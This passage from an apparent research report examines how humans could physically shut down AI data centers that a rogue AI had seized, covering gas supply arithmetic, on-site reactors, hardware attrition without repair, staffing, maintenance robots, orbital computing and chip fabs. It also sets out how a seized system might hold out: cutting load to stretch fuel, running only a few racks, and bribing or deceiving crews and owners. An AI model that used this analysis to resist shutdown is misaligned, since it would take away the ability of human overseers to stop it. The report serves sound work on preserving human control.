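The project is still being pursued. In September the state's Supreme Court unanimously lifted a stay on its air quality permit (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). Energy Transfer has also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate pipelines, to approve the pipeline's route. New Mexico's attorney general called the commission's review "inadequate" in October (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). Approval could allow Energy Transfer to take state-owned land for the pipeline, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that companies with federal approval for an interstate pipeline can do so.

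This case is good evidence that officials can delay an unbuilt plant, but weaker evidence about one that is already running. Refusing a land crossing takes no force, and the delay hurts the developer. At Memphis, xAI ran some of its turbines without permits, and the legal fight over them continued in November 2026, two years after the first ones started. A permit restrains a company that expects a court to enforce it. A seized campus whose owner ignored the courts would keep running until someone closed a gas valve or entered the site.

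Withholding the plant's crew would take much longer to shut it down than closing its gas valve. Jefferies estimates that a gas engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major overhaul. An engine running 80 percent of the time would reach that point in about 6 to 11 years, though it would need routine servicing much sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year down for maintenance, and that veteran energy developers think off-grid sites have not solved some important engineering problems. These figures do not cover how long the computers would last without repair.

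### A week without the pipeline

The gas valve is the strongest remaining physical chokepoint at most of these sites, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly it would work. Suppose a campus uses 1 gigawatt and its generators need 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each kilowatt-hour, which is reasonable for a mix of engines and small turbines. In a day the campus uses 24 million kilowatt-hours, so it burns

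*24 million × 9,000 = 216 billion Btu*.

A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so this comes to 0.21 billion cubic feet a day, or about 1.5 billion a week.

The pipe itself holds very little of that. If someone closed a valve ten miles upstream on a two-foot-wide pipeline running at 800 pounds per square inch, the pipe beyond the valve would hold roughly 10 million cubic feet of gas, a little over an hour's fuel. The generators could not use all of it because the pressure would fall as they drew it down.

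To run for a week on stored gas, the campus would have to keep it as a liquid, which takes up about one six-hundredth of the space. It would need about 69,000 cubic meters of liquid, less than half of what a large tank at a gas import terminal holds. A rich company could build such a tank, but doing so would take years of preparation, and the tank would be easy to see. Deliveries by road would be even easier to notice. A tanker truck carries around 10,000 gallons of liquefied gas, so the campus would need about 250 deliveries a day, or one every six minutes.

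There seems to be no public record of how much fuel these campuses store. Thomas's feature list for Cleanview's new tracker includes each plant's generators, output and permits, but not its fuel reserves. If a gas campus lost its pipeline, the usual three or four days of diesel for its full load would still keep it running for well under a week. A campus that relied on spare gas engines instead of diesel could lose power within about an hour, which would make it easier to shut down from outside than an ordinary data center on the grid.

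But a seized system wouldn't have to keep the whole campus running, and keeping a few important programs running would take much less fuel than running a business. If it shut down nine tenths of the load, three days of diesel would last about a month and a week's worth of liquefied gas would last about ten weeks. These figures are rough because the power used by cooling and other equipment would not fall in exact proportion.

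A campus beside a gas field might depend on fewer outsiders for its fuel. Texas has by far the most planned on-site capacity, which Thomas attributes partly to gas from the Permian Basin, one of the country's main producing regions. Microsoft's 2026 deals include one with the oil and gas company Chevron for 2.7 gigawatts. Someone would still have to run the wells and treat the gas, but if one owner controlled the wells, the pipeline and the generators, no separate supplier could refuse to deliver.

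### Do a few huge campuses make it easier?

The concentration of so much computing in a small number of enormous sites may help human control, because a government that wanted to stop a large amount of it quickly would have only a few places to go. Five states account for 83 percent of the capacity in Cleanview's mid-2026 count. A gigawatt gas plant is also hard to hide, since it needs a pipeline and gives off a lot of heat and exhaust. People living within a few hundred feet of Vantage's turbines in Virginia compare the noise to jet engines.

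People could also tolerate a cutoff for longer if the pipeline served only the campus, since hospitals and homes would keep their normal supply. Households might even pay less for gas, because the campus would no longer add to demand. Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* that these sites' demand for gas pushes up costs for homes and businesses.

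On the other hand, an AI system that gained control of one large campus could have more computing power than it would get from hundreds of small sites, and it would have to deceive or win over only one company and one plant crew. The owner would also have strong reasons to resist a shutdown. Thomas estimates that a 1-gigawatt campus earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year. A state that depended on the taxes and jobs might take the owner's side. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that trillions of dollars of AI investment could be at risk if the giant projects run into trouble. Governments are slower to act on uncertain evidence when that much money is at stake.

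A large campus also makes closing the gas valve an imprecise way to stop one system. If a rogue system rented 10 megawatts on a 1-gigawatt campus, closing the valve would shut down about a hundred times as much computing as necessary, most of it belonging to ordinary customers. Someone who knew which racks the system was using could unplug only those, but satellite images would not show who rents them.

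Concentration helps most when a government controls the territory, knows that a whole site is dangerous and is willing to close it. It helps much less against a tenant nobody has noticed or a campus that its host government protects, and it doesn't help against copies of a model that are already in other data centers.

### Staying on the grid, and who makes the rules

Most of the argument for connecting data centers to the grid concerns pollution and cost. Cohen and colleagues at RMI call grid-connected sites cleaner, more affordable and fast enough, and discuss how to shorten the connection waits that drive developers away. Hausfather estimates that off-grid sites emit 60 to 80 percent more than grid-connected ones. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built every gas plant they have announced at US data centers, the plants would emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent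 a year. Newsroom America reports that this is 152 million more than if the same sites used grid power. On reliability, EPRI notes that a grid pools many power sources, so its customers don't depend on any one of them.

Developers can fairly reply that a cheap connection is of little use to them if it takes seven years to arrive. BloombergNEF found that most policies to speed up connections are too new to judge. The evidence is better for making applicants put money down, which removes speculative projects from the queue. After one Ohio utility introduced such terms for large customers, requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13.

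A faster grid connection would restore the utility's ability to disconnect a site only if the site then gave up its own power plant. "Non-firm" connections, one of the policies BloombergNEF reviews, might do more for human control. They give a customer power sooner if it agrees that the utility may reduce its supply when the grid is short of power. Utilities would then have the legal right to cut a data center's power and regular practice in doing it, though a site that started its own generators would keep computing.

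Replacing the gas with on-site solar panels and batteries would reduce emissions but leave outsiders with no fuel to withhold. Small reactors would also make it harder to stop a site by withholding fuel, because they can run for years on one load. BloombergNEF says renewables have so far played an extremely limited role at these sites, because they need more land and cannot produce power on demand.

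No single regulator is in charge of private power. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) describes utilities and regulators as still working out the boundary between private plants and the public grid, including who pays for the grid those sites can use as backup. The New Mexico project has needed decisions from the state land office, a federal commission and the state's highest court. The US Senate has opened an investigation into many of the companies in Cleanview's first report. An official who wanted to shut down a running campus because of what its AI was doing would probably have to rely on emergency powers, or on laws about land, air and pipelines.

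## Reactor tests and nuclear contracts for data centers

A gas-powered campus needs a constant flow of fuel, but a reactor holds months or years of fuel in its core. A data center with its own reactor could therefore outlast most fuel blockades.

No data center with its own on-site reactor was operating commercially by late 2026. Five small test reactors sustained a chain reaction that summer, but none was a working power plant. Technology companies had announced nuclear deals for up to 13 gigawatts, but the power due soonest will come through the public grid, where a utility can still disconnect the customer.

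### How long the fuel lasts

Conventional nuclear plants typically have 18 to 24 months of fuel on site, according to EPRI's *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide for data center companies. If deliveries stopped at a random moment, the average plant would have about half of that left, or 9 to 12 months. Some newer designs would run much longer. The American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2025) reports that the reactor company Oklo expects its 75-megawatt Aurora to run for ten years without refueling. Nobody has built an Aurora yet, so this is a design goal.

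Nuclear fuel is also compact enough to stockpile. A plant that supplies 1 gigawatt of electricity produces about 3 gigawatts of heat, which comes to roughly 1,100 gigawatt-days in a year. A metric ton of ordinary reactor fuel yields around 50 gigawatt-days, so the plant uses

*1,100 ÷ 50 = 22 tons a year*.

A few trucks could deliver that much, compared with the 250 tankers a day that a gas campus of the same size would need.

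A gas-powered campus can stretch its stored fuel by switching off most of its servers, but this is harder with a reactor. EPRI notes that nuclear plants typically run at a fixed power level, and varying the output can wear out components and waste fuel. Even so, fuel would rarely be the first thing to run out at a nuclear-powered campus. How long the campus could run would depend on its crew, spare parts and computers.

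### What the 2026 tests achieved

In August 2025 the US Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a program that aimed to have at least three new reactors critical by July 4, 2026. Four companies met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Antares Nuclear was first, in early June, followed by Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy. Aalo Atomics started its reactor at 12:20 a.m. on July 4. Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas followed on August 5, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). Outside this group, Westinghouse completed similar tests of its eVinci microreactor (a reactor that usually generates less than 50 megawatts) in Nevada, according to Patel's *Westinghouse eVinci Reaches Criticality Milestone at Nevada Test Site* (2026).

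A reactor is critical when each atom that splits causes, on average, exactly one more to split. The reaction can then sustain itself at almost any power. Zero-power criticality means reaching this point while producing too little heat to generate useful electricity. The Department of Energy's *CX-271014* (2026), an environmental record, lists the maximum power of Groves as 100 watts, about as much as an old light bulb. To generate 10 megawatts of electricity, Aalo's planned power reactor must produce 30 megawatts of heat, 300,000 times the maximum for Groves.

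At 100 watts the fuel barely warms up. Engineers can check the physics of the core, the control rods and the procedures for loading fuel, but they learn little about how the cooling system and turbine will work or how materials will withstand years of heat and radiation. They also get little practice managing the heat that a power reactor's core gives off after shutdown. Data Center Frontier's *Nuclear Momentum Meets the Megawatt Test* (2026) points out that the four companies that met the deadline have yet to demonstrate full-power electricity systems, reliability over several years or repeatable manufacturing.

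Valar went somewhat further than the others, raising its reactor to about 10 kilowatts of heat and using power from it to run some Nvidia hardware. A standard AI rack draws more than ten times that much electrical power.

Groves is a prototype for making medical and industrial isotopes, not electricity. Kaufman reports in *Nuclear startup Oklo splits its first atoms in test reactor* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the US, rejected Oklo's application for a power reactor in 2022, and that the company had not reapplied by August 2026. In 2025, Oklo expected its first Aurora to be in commercial operation by late 2027 or early 2028.

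The tests are better evidence of how fast companies can build. Aalo took less than eight months from breaking ground to criticality. A power plant needs much more equipment, but if developers can keep even part of that speed, the long construction times of older reactors will be a poor guide to how long new ones take.

### The Aalo and Crusoe demonstration

Aalo plans the most direct test of powering a data center with a reactor. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with Crusoe, an AI data center builder, to power one of Crusoe's factory-built data centers at Idaho National Laboratory in 2027. The companies call this a proof of concept and hope to install 50-megawatt plants at Crusoe's own sites by the end of 2029 (Crusoe (2026)).

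Aalo had begun work on the 10-megawatt reactor for the demonstration by July. This reactor is separate from the one that reached criticality, although Capacity's *Can nuclear power the AI factory?* (2026) attributes that milestone to Aalo-X, the planned power plant. Aalo is also assembling a full-scale system without nuclear fuel that will circulate 60,000 pounds of liquid sodium to test the cooling and power equipment. The commercial plant would connect five 10-megawatt reactors to one turbine.

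In POWER Magazine's *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration Pairing Nuclear Power and AI*, Aalo's chief executive, Matt Loszak, says the company wants to test the system with and without a grid connection, and to study maintenance, refueling and equipment failures. The tests without the grid matter most for physical leverage over AI. If the reactor can follow the fast power swings of AI computing for months without the grid, a nuclear-powered site would need little outside electricity. A test lasting a few hours would be much weaker evidence of this.

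By late October, Antares had secured a multi-year fuel agreement with the manufacturer BWX Technologies, but its first electricity-producing reactor was still under Department of Energy review (Patel (2026), in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*).

### What the contracts will deliver

Large technology companies have mostly chosen to buy nuclear power rather than own reactors. *Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts announced deals for up to 13 gigawatts. About 6.9 gigawatts are covered by purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy power at a fixed price. The other 6.1 gigawatts are covered by partnerships with reactor developers, mostly on undisclosed terms and for designs that nobody has yet commercialized.

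| Buyer | Seller or plant | Type of deal | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Vistra plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | Purchase | 2.6 GW | Plants running, with upgrades to come |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Purchase | 1.9 GW | Plant running, full supply by 2032 |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | Purchase | 1.1 GW | Plant running |
| Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania | Purchase | 0.8 GW | Restart due in 2027 |
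| Google | Kairos Power | Purchase | 0.5 GW | First 50 MW in 2030, the rest by 2035 |
| Meta | TerraPower | Partnership | 2.8 GW | 2032 to 2035 |
| Google | Elementl | Partnership | 1.8 GW | 2035 |
| Meta | Oklo | Partnership | 1.2 GW | Full capacity by 2034 |
| Amazon | X-energy | Partnership | 0.3 GW | Construction to begin by 2030 |

Most of the purchased capacity comes from older plants that supply the grid, so under these contracts the utility can still disconnect a data center. At Clinton, Meta buys the plant's clean energy credits rather than its electricity, which still goes to the regional market. Google has since made a $4.3 billion deal with Clinton's owner, Constellation, which will add 890 megawatts by upgrading equipment (Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*).

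Amazon bought a data center campus from Talen Energy, the owner of the nearby Susquehanna nuclear plant, and proposed to take power directly from the plant, behind the meter. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the proposal in November 2024 because the plan did not adequately protect other electricity customers from unfair costs. Under a June 2025 agreement, the power goes through the grid instead, an arrangement that did not need the commission's approval.

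The regulator's decision preserved a physical chokepoint, but for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A company that found a fair way to share the costs could propose a direct connection again.

The restarted Crane plant will also connect to the grid rather than power an islanded site. Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019 for financial reasons, and Microsoft has agreed to buy all of its output for 20 years. In June 2026 the energy commission let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from a plant near Philadelphia to Crane (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Federal regulators expected power by mid-2027 (The Express, *Concern persists as former Three Mile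 Island nuclear plant progresses*, 2026), while Constellation was aiming for the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026).

### Why a reactor still needs a grid

EPRI thinks reactors are unlikely to be connected only to a data center, except in special cases such as remote sites. For most plants, outside power is the preferred supply during a shutdown or when something goes wrong. Reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt must keep the coolant hot enough to stay liquid, because solidified coolant could damage the plant beyond repair.

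The data center can also disrupt the reactor. If a transformer fails and the computers suddenly stop drawing power, the reactor loses its only customer and may shut down automatically. On a large grid, other customers would absorb much of the change. A reactor also needs to stop for several days at a time for refueling and maintenance, when the data center would need another source of power.

Several cross-connected reactors with batteries could solve much of this, so an islanded site is more expensive but not impossible. These problems also give outsiders less leverage than a gas valve does. Cutting the grid connection might shut down the reactor, but a company that had prepared for this could keep running.

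### People, licenses and fuel

The reactor's operators could still stop it within seconds by inserting the control rods. They would often work for a different company than the computers' owner. EPRI says utilities typically own and operate nuclear plants, and thinks a data center company is unlikely to run its own. An AI system that had deceived or won over the data center's owner would have to win over the reactor crew too. Replacing trained operators would also be much harder than hiring another technician from an agency.

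Remote operation could weaken this lever. US rules have traditionally required a licensed operator at the controls of a running power reactor. Some microreactor developers want to run their plants from a distance with few or no staff on site, but none of the 2026 test reactors ran at useful power long enough to show that this would work. People could stop a remotely operated reactor by cutting its link to the control room if it had to shut down whenever it lost contact. If it could keep running by itself, neither cutting the link nor withdrawing the operators would stop it quickly.

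Nuclear plants also have armed guards. The guards could let the police in, but if they stayed loyal to the owner, a reactor site could be harder to enter than a gas plant. Fear of a radiation release might also discourage a government from using force. Cutting the cables between the reactor and the computers would be a better option, provided the plant could handle the sudden loss of demand.

Licensing gives governments leverage mainly before a reactor starts. Once the reactor is running, its license has the same weakness as a gas plant's air permit. The NRC's rejection of Oklo's application shows that the commission can hold up a well-funded company for years, but the government is trying to speed up approvals. A May 2025 executive order gave the commission 18 months to decide on new reactors. In October 2026, the commission finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants use data from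 government demonstration projects (Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

Fuel remains a chokepoint because few companies can enrich uranium (raise the share of atoms that split easily) or make it into finished fuel. Data Center Frontier reports that about 77 percent of the enrichment services US reactor operators bought in 2025 were foreign. Several new designs also need fuel enriched further than standard reactor fuel, and the rules for producing and transporting it are still incomplete. Some developers hope to use other sources, and the Department of Energy is negotiating with Oklo and four other companies over nearly 20 metric tons of surplus plutonium, some of which could become reactor fuel.

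Withholding fuel can prevent a new reactor from starting, but it affects a running one only when its current load is used up. If Oklo's reactor ran for ten years between refuelings, as designed, an embargo that began at a random moment would take about five years on average to stop it. By then, people might have lost the will to maintain the embargo, or the AI system might have gained enough power elsewhere to end it.

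### Before and after 2030

On-site nuclear power is unlikely to change physical leverage over large AI campuses before the 2030s. Even if Aalo installed ten of its 50-megawatt plants by the end of 2029, together they would supply 500 megawatts, about a tenth of the on-site gas power that US data centers had in November 2026.

A small reactor could matter sooner in a partial seizure, because a system might need only a few megawatts to keep running. If each rack drew 125 kilowatts and cooling and other equipment added 30 percent, a 10-megawatt reactor could power about 60 racks, or about 4,400 GPUs. That is far too few to train the largest models but enough to run many copies of one. However, the first site of this kind is a poor candidate for a seizure because it will be at a federal laboratory with government staff nearby.

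The risk grows if reactors begin to replace gas at large campuses. Blue Energy, a nuclear developer, plans to supply a Crusoe campus in Texas with gas power from 2028 and switch by 2031 to a nuclear plant of up to 1.5 gigawatts (World Nuclear News' *Blue Energy and Crusoe plan Texas nuclear-powered data centre*). The federal government is negotiating a similar gas-first project at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

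These dates could easily slip. Pendleton and Schuessler note that new nuclear plants have usually taken 10 to 15 years from planning to operation, and that the latest US project, two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, finished seven years late. Factory-built reactors may avoid some of those delays, but their developers have not yet delivered one to a paying data center.

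## Failure records: how long computing runs without repair

A data center with a reactor or a secure gas supply could have power for years, but its computers and cooling equipment would keep breaking. If the technicians left, most of the processors would probably still work two years later, provided the cooling and the network kept running. Whether they would is less certain, because operators have published far more about processor failures than about unmaintained cooling.

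### How often large clusters fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of them. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

Meta's newer record, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), lists 678 interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78 percent. The GPUs' high-speed memory accounted for 23 percent, network switches and cables for 5 percent, and the cooling system for only two interruptions. The job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. Meta's engineers found that on 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes.

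A failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs mostly reflects the number of parts. It works out to one failure per GPU every 3.4 years, and a restart fixes many of those. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links: if each lasts five years on average, one would fail about every 26 minutes in a cluster with 100,000 of them.

Failure records from training also make faults look more disruptive than they would be for a finished model. Training requires thousands of GPUs to work in step, so one failure can stop them all. A finished model can run on one or a few servers, unaffected by faults elsewhere in the building. A seized system whose main goal was survival would be running a finished model.

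### What software can fix

Repairs were once entirely manual, according to *HardwareDx* (2026), but software now finds and isolates faulty machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from the software company Lablup, describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 recent Nvidia GPUs. The usual remedy for every GPU error code it lists is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, all of which software can do. ByteDance's software dealt with more than 44,000 faults on 9,600 GPUs in three months while keeping training productive 97 percent of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

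Routing work around a broken machine doesn't repair it, though. When a storage drive fault began stopping servers at Meta, the automation removed those servers from the job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which software tries a reboot or power cycle and some faults go to the vendor. Without a vendor, machines with those faults would stay out of service. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) adds that servers whose GPUs repeatedly drop out are unlikely to recover on their own.

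*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful record of how many faults need new parts. It describes a small, unusual cluster built from 128 second-hand GPUs and run for a year. Only eight of the cluster's 58 incidents required new parts: five ordinary processors (CPUs), two network cards and one GPU. The team had tested the GPUs beforehand and discarded weak ones, which probably reduced failures.

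But each of their servers held eight GPUs. If each failed CPU had disabled a different server and nobody had replaced the CPUs, the cluster would have lost 40 GPUs, or 31 percent of its capacity, in a year when only one GPU needed replacing. GPU failure rates alone can therefore make an unattended site look much more reliable than it is.

### An attrition example

A report summarized by the market research firm TrendForce used Meta's Llama 3 figures to estimate that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, counting faults in their memory. If that rate stays constant and nobody replaces anything, the share still working after five years is

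*(1 − 0.09)⁵ = 0.62*.

The same formula gives 91 percent after one year and 83 percent after two.

This assumes that cooling, power, networking and storage all hold. It also treats every counted failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic because a reset would revive some of the GPUs. But it leaves out failures in the rest of the server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at its AI clusters, with many cases needing vendor repair. If all of those failures were permanent, the hardware would run down much faster.

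| Failure rate | Source | Working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | TrendForce | 91% | 83% | 62% |
| 2% a month | *ReviveMoE* | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| 5% a month | *ReviveMoE* | 54% | 29% | 5% |

Without repairs, training would suffer well before all the chips failed. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) explains that one dead GPU limits the whole group linked to it. If 9 percent of GPUs failed each year, only 47 percent of eight-GPU servers would have all eight working after one year, and 2 percent after five. Operators cover such losses with spares. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues estimate in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity. Without repairs, a training job that needed complete servers would use up that reserve in roughly three weeks to three months. It could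 then restart on fewer servers, but it would keep shrinking as more GPUs failed.

The constant failure rate is also a simplification, because failures cluster in weak machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Predict, Prioritize* that 64 percent of future failures occurred in the 5 percent of machines their software ranked riskiest. Once those machines had failed, the rest might fail more slowly, at least until they wore out. It is unclear how soon they would wear out, but it can take longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for a GPU's life. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) wrote that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization.

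### When the whole hall stops

A broken coolant pump can stop a hall full of processors, whereas a broken GPU removes only one. Suppose a rack gives off 125 kilowatts of heat and its cooling loop holds 100 liters of water. If the loop couldn't release that heat, the water would warm by 20 degrees Celsius in a little over a minute. The chips would slow down and then shut down automatically.

Two of Meta's 678 interruptions involved cooling, but this is weak evidence that cooling would last without people, because Meta's crews were maintaining it. Halls have spare pumps, but somebody has to clean the filters, stop leaks and fix a failed pump before the spare fails too. Facility and environmental problems made up 13 percent of the fault tickets at a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*).

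Shared faults also caused most of the worst outages in the one long record that lists such outages. Cui and colleagues studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, for 855 days. It had eight system-wide outages, none of them caused by GPU errors. Three came from the network, two from file storage and two from maintenance. The other happened when a tornado disturbed the power supply.

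Excluding maintenance, that is one outage about every 143 days, and engineers restored the system each time. If just one in ten of these outages had needed a manual repair that nobody made, Delta would have stopped permanently after about four years on average. With GPUs failing at 9 percent a year, more than two thirds of them would still have worked at that point.

A seized system could run longer without repair by using only a few racks, which would need less cooling and free the remaining pumps as spares. It would still need at least one complete path for power, coolant and data.

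### The people on site

Data center technicians swap cables and failed parts, reseat components that have lost contact, and restart machines that don't respond to remote commands. Electricians, mechanics and plumbers maintain the power and cooling. A large campus employs hundreds of people. When Meta announced its Louisiana campus in 2024, it expected 500 or more permanent jobs there.

Replacing failed processors takes only a few technicians. A campus with 100,000 GPUs and a 9 percent annual failure rate would lose about 25 a day. At two hours per replacement, that is full-time work for around ten technicians. An AI system that had stockpiled parts could therefore keep its processors running with a crew small enough to bribe or deceive, though it would need other people to maintain the chillers, pumps and switchgear. This makes a walkout less effective than one would expect from the total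 headcount.

### Robots in the aisles

Robots already do some routine work in data centers, but very little of it is repair. Robot dogs costing up to $300,000 patrol some of the largest American sites (Angelo, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, 2026). At several Meta sites, machines move heavy racks and track inventory. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports, citing WIRED, that the inventory robots struggle with corners and cables and cannot tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers have to move some of them between buildings by hand.

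Repair robots are still in trials. Since June 2025 Meta has tested two dual-armed robots on network cabling in Altoona, Iowa, where they work under supervision and more slowly than people. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that restarts servers and, in Ohio, machines that reseat components. One worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80 percent of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, and the head of one robotics company said the industry had produced many pilots but "no provable working solution."

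Even the simpler robots would help an unattended site, because they could reseat a card or press a power button to restore some machines that software alone could not. None of Meta's reported trials covers replacing a leaking pipe or a failed transformer, and the company is training thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

### Sealed under the sea, and out of reach in orbit

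In the best-known test of computing that nobody could repair, Microsoft sank a sealed, nitrogen-filled cylinder holding 855 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018 and raised it two years later. Six of the servers (0.7 percent) had failed, compared with eight of 135 (5.9 percent) in a matching group on land. Microsoft suspected that fewer failed underwater because the dry nitrogen prevented corrosion and nobody was there to bump them.

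The trial shows that a site designed to run without people can do so for two years, and that their absence may reduce some faults. But the trial used ordinary servers, not densely packed AI racks, and a cable from shore supplied their power. Microsoft also planned for the isolation from the start, whereas a campus whose staff left suddenly would be unprepared.

Satellites would be even harder to reach for repair crews or anyone trying to shut them down. They would run on solar power, so people would have no fuel to withhold, and there would be no building to enter. On November 25, 2026, US regulators cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). Nvidia has adapted its Vera Rubin computing platform for space with SpaceX's help (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform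 for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026), and Google has booked a Blue Origin rocket for its own orbital computing project (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

A large fleet of orbital computing satellites is probably many years away. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects at most a pilot fleet. He used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's license, but his main figures come from official filings. The license requires SpaceX to have at least one satellite in orbit by November 2033. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches annually, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year.

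Launches would also be the main chokepoint for such a fleet once it was running. Replacing failed chips would require new satellites, so refusing to launch them would reduce the fleet's computing capacity over years. Closing the ground stations would cut the fleet off from its users and operators sooner, but satellites that could steer themselves might keep computing.

### Years for the chips, unknown for the building

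Processor failures alone would take years to stop a seized system. If the system needed only a tenth of its original GPUs, it could run for about 24 years while losing 9 percent of them a year, though the chips would probably wear out from age first. If it lost 5 percent a month, it could still run for nearly four years. At a gas-powered campus, fuel would run out long before that. At a site with its own reactor, the cooling system, the network or some part of the power equipment would most likely fail first, which could take anywhere from days to years.

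No operator appears to have published a trial in which a large, liquid-cooled AI cluster ran with nobody on site. The published records also don't separate cooling and power faults that an operator can clear remotely from those that need a person in the building. A company could test this at modest cost by locking one hall for six months, allowing only remote control, and recording what stopped the machines.

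## Chip plants: automation plans, a labor dispute and the work people still do

An AI system would eventually need new processors, even if its existing ones lasted for years, and only a chip plant, or fab, can make them. Fabs already move wafers (the thin silicon discs that become chips) and schedule their machines with little human help. People still maintain the machines, trace faults and tune the process. When many Samsung Electronics workers skipped one night shift in April 2026, activity on one production line fell by almost three quarters. Samsung reportedly wants fabs with nobody on the production floor by 2030, but it does not plan to put its new maintenance robots to work before 2028.

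### How a fab runs

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make a layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with photoresist (a liquid that changes when light hits it), project a pattern onto the coating, and etch away the film wherever the pattern leaves it uncovered. They then clean and measure the wafer before starting the next layer. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months.

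Modern fabs move wafers between machines automatically, in sealed boxes of up to 25 carried along ceiling rails. Scheduling software tracks and routes thousands of these boxes. Sensors record the pressure, temperature and gas flow inside each machine, and other software adjusts the settings or stops the machine if the readings drift. Operators mostly monitor this from screens outside the cleanroom, partly because skin and clothing shed particles that ruin chips.

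Much of the remaining work is manual. Residue builds up inside an etching machine, for example, so technicians regularly open it, clean it and replace worn parts. They then pump the air out and run test wafers to check whether the machine behaves slightly differently. Process engineers trace defects to their causes. If chips near the edge of the wafer begin to fail, the cause might be a worn ring in one machine or a bad batch of chemicals from weeks earlier.

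Tiny errors matter because there are so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined just one wafer in a thousand, the share that survived would be

*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37*.

Industry insiders cited in TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署* put automation at 90 percent in the front end of chipmaking, which builds circuits on the wafer, and 80 percent in the back end, which cuts up the wafer and packages the chips. People still replace parts and maintain equipment. The article doesn't define the percentages, so they don't show that a fab could lose 90 percent of its staff.

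TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024. It expected its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people. The company's workforce has grown faster than its output. In 2019 it had about 51,000 employees and shipped 10.1 million wafers, or 5 employees per thousand wafers. In 2024 it shipped 12.9 million, or 6.5 employees per thousand. This is a crude measure, because newer chips take more steps to make and the total includes researchers and people hired for fabs that had not opened yet. But these figures show no sign that automation is reducing the number of people working in TSMC's plants.

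Some of the work no longer requires a visit to the fab. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines (which project the patterns), used headsets with cameras to guide local technicians through repairs. Samsung has begun sharing live production data with about 60 partners, mainly equipment suppliers, so they can diagnose some faults remotely, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026).

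Remote diagnosis reduces the number of people on the fab floor, but the fab still needs the engineers who do the diagnosis. Working remotely also makes those engineers easier to replace, because an AI system could do the job of someone who works entirely through a screen, or impersonate that person, long before it could change a worn part.

### Plans for fabs without people

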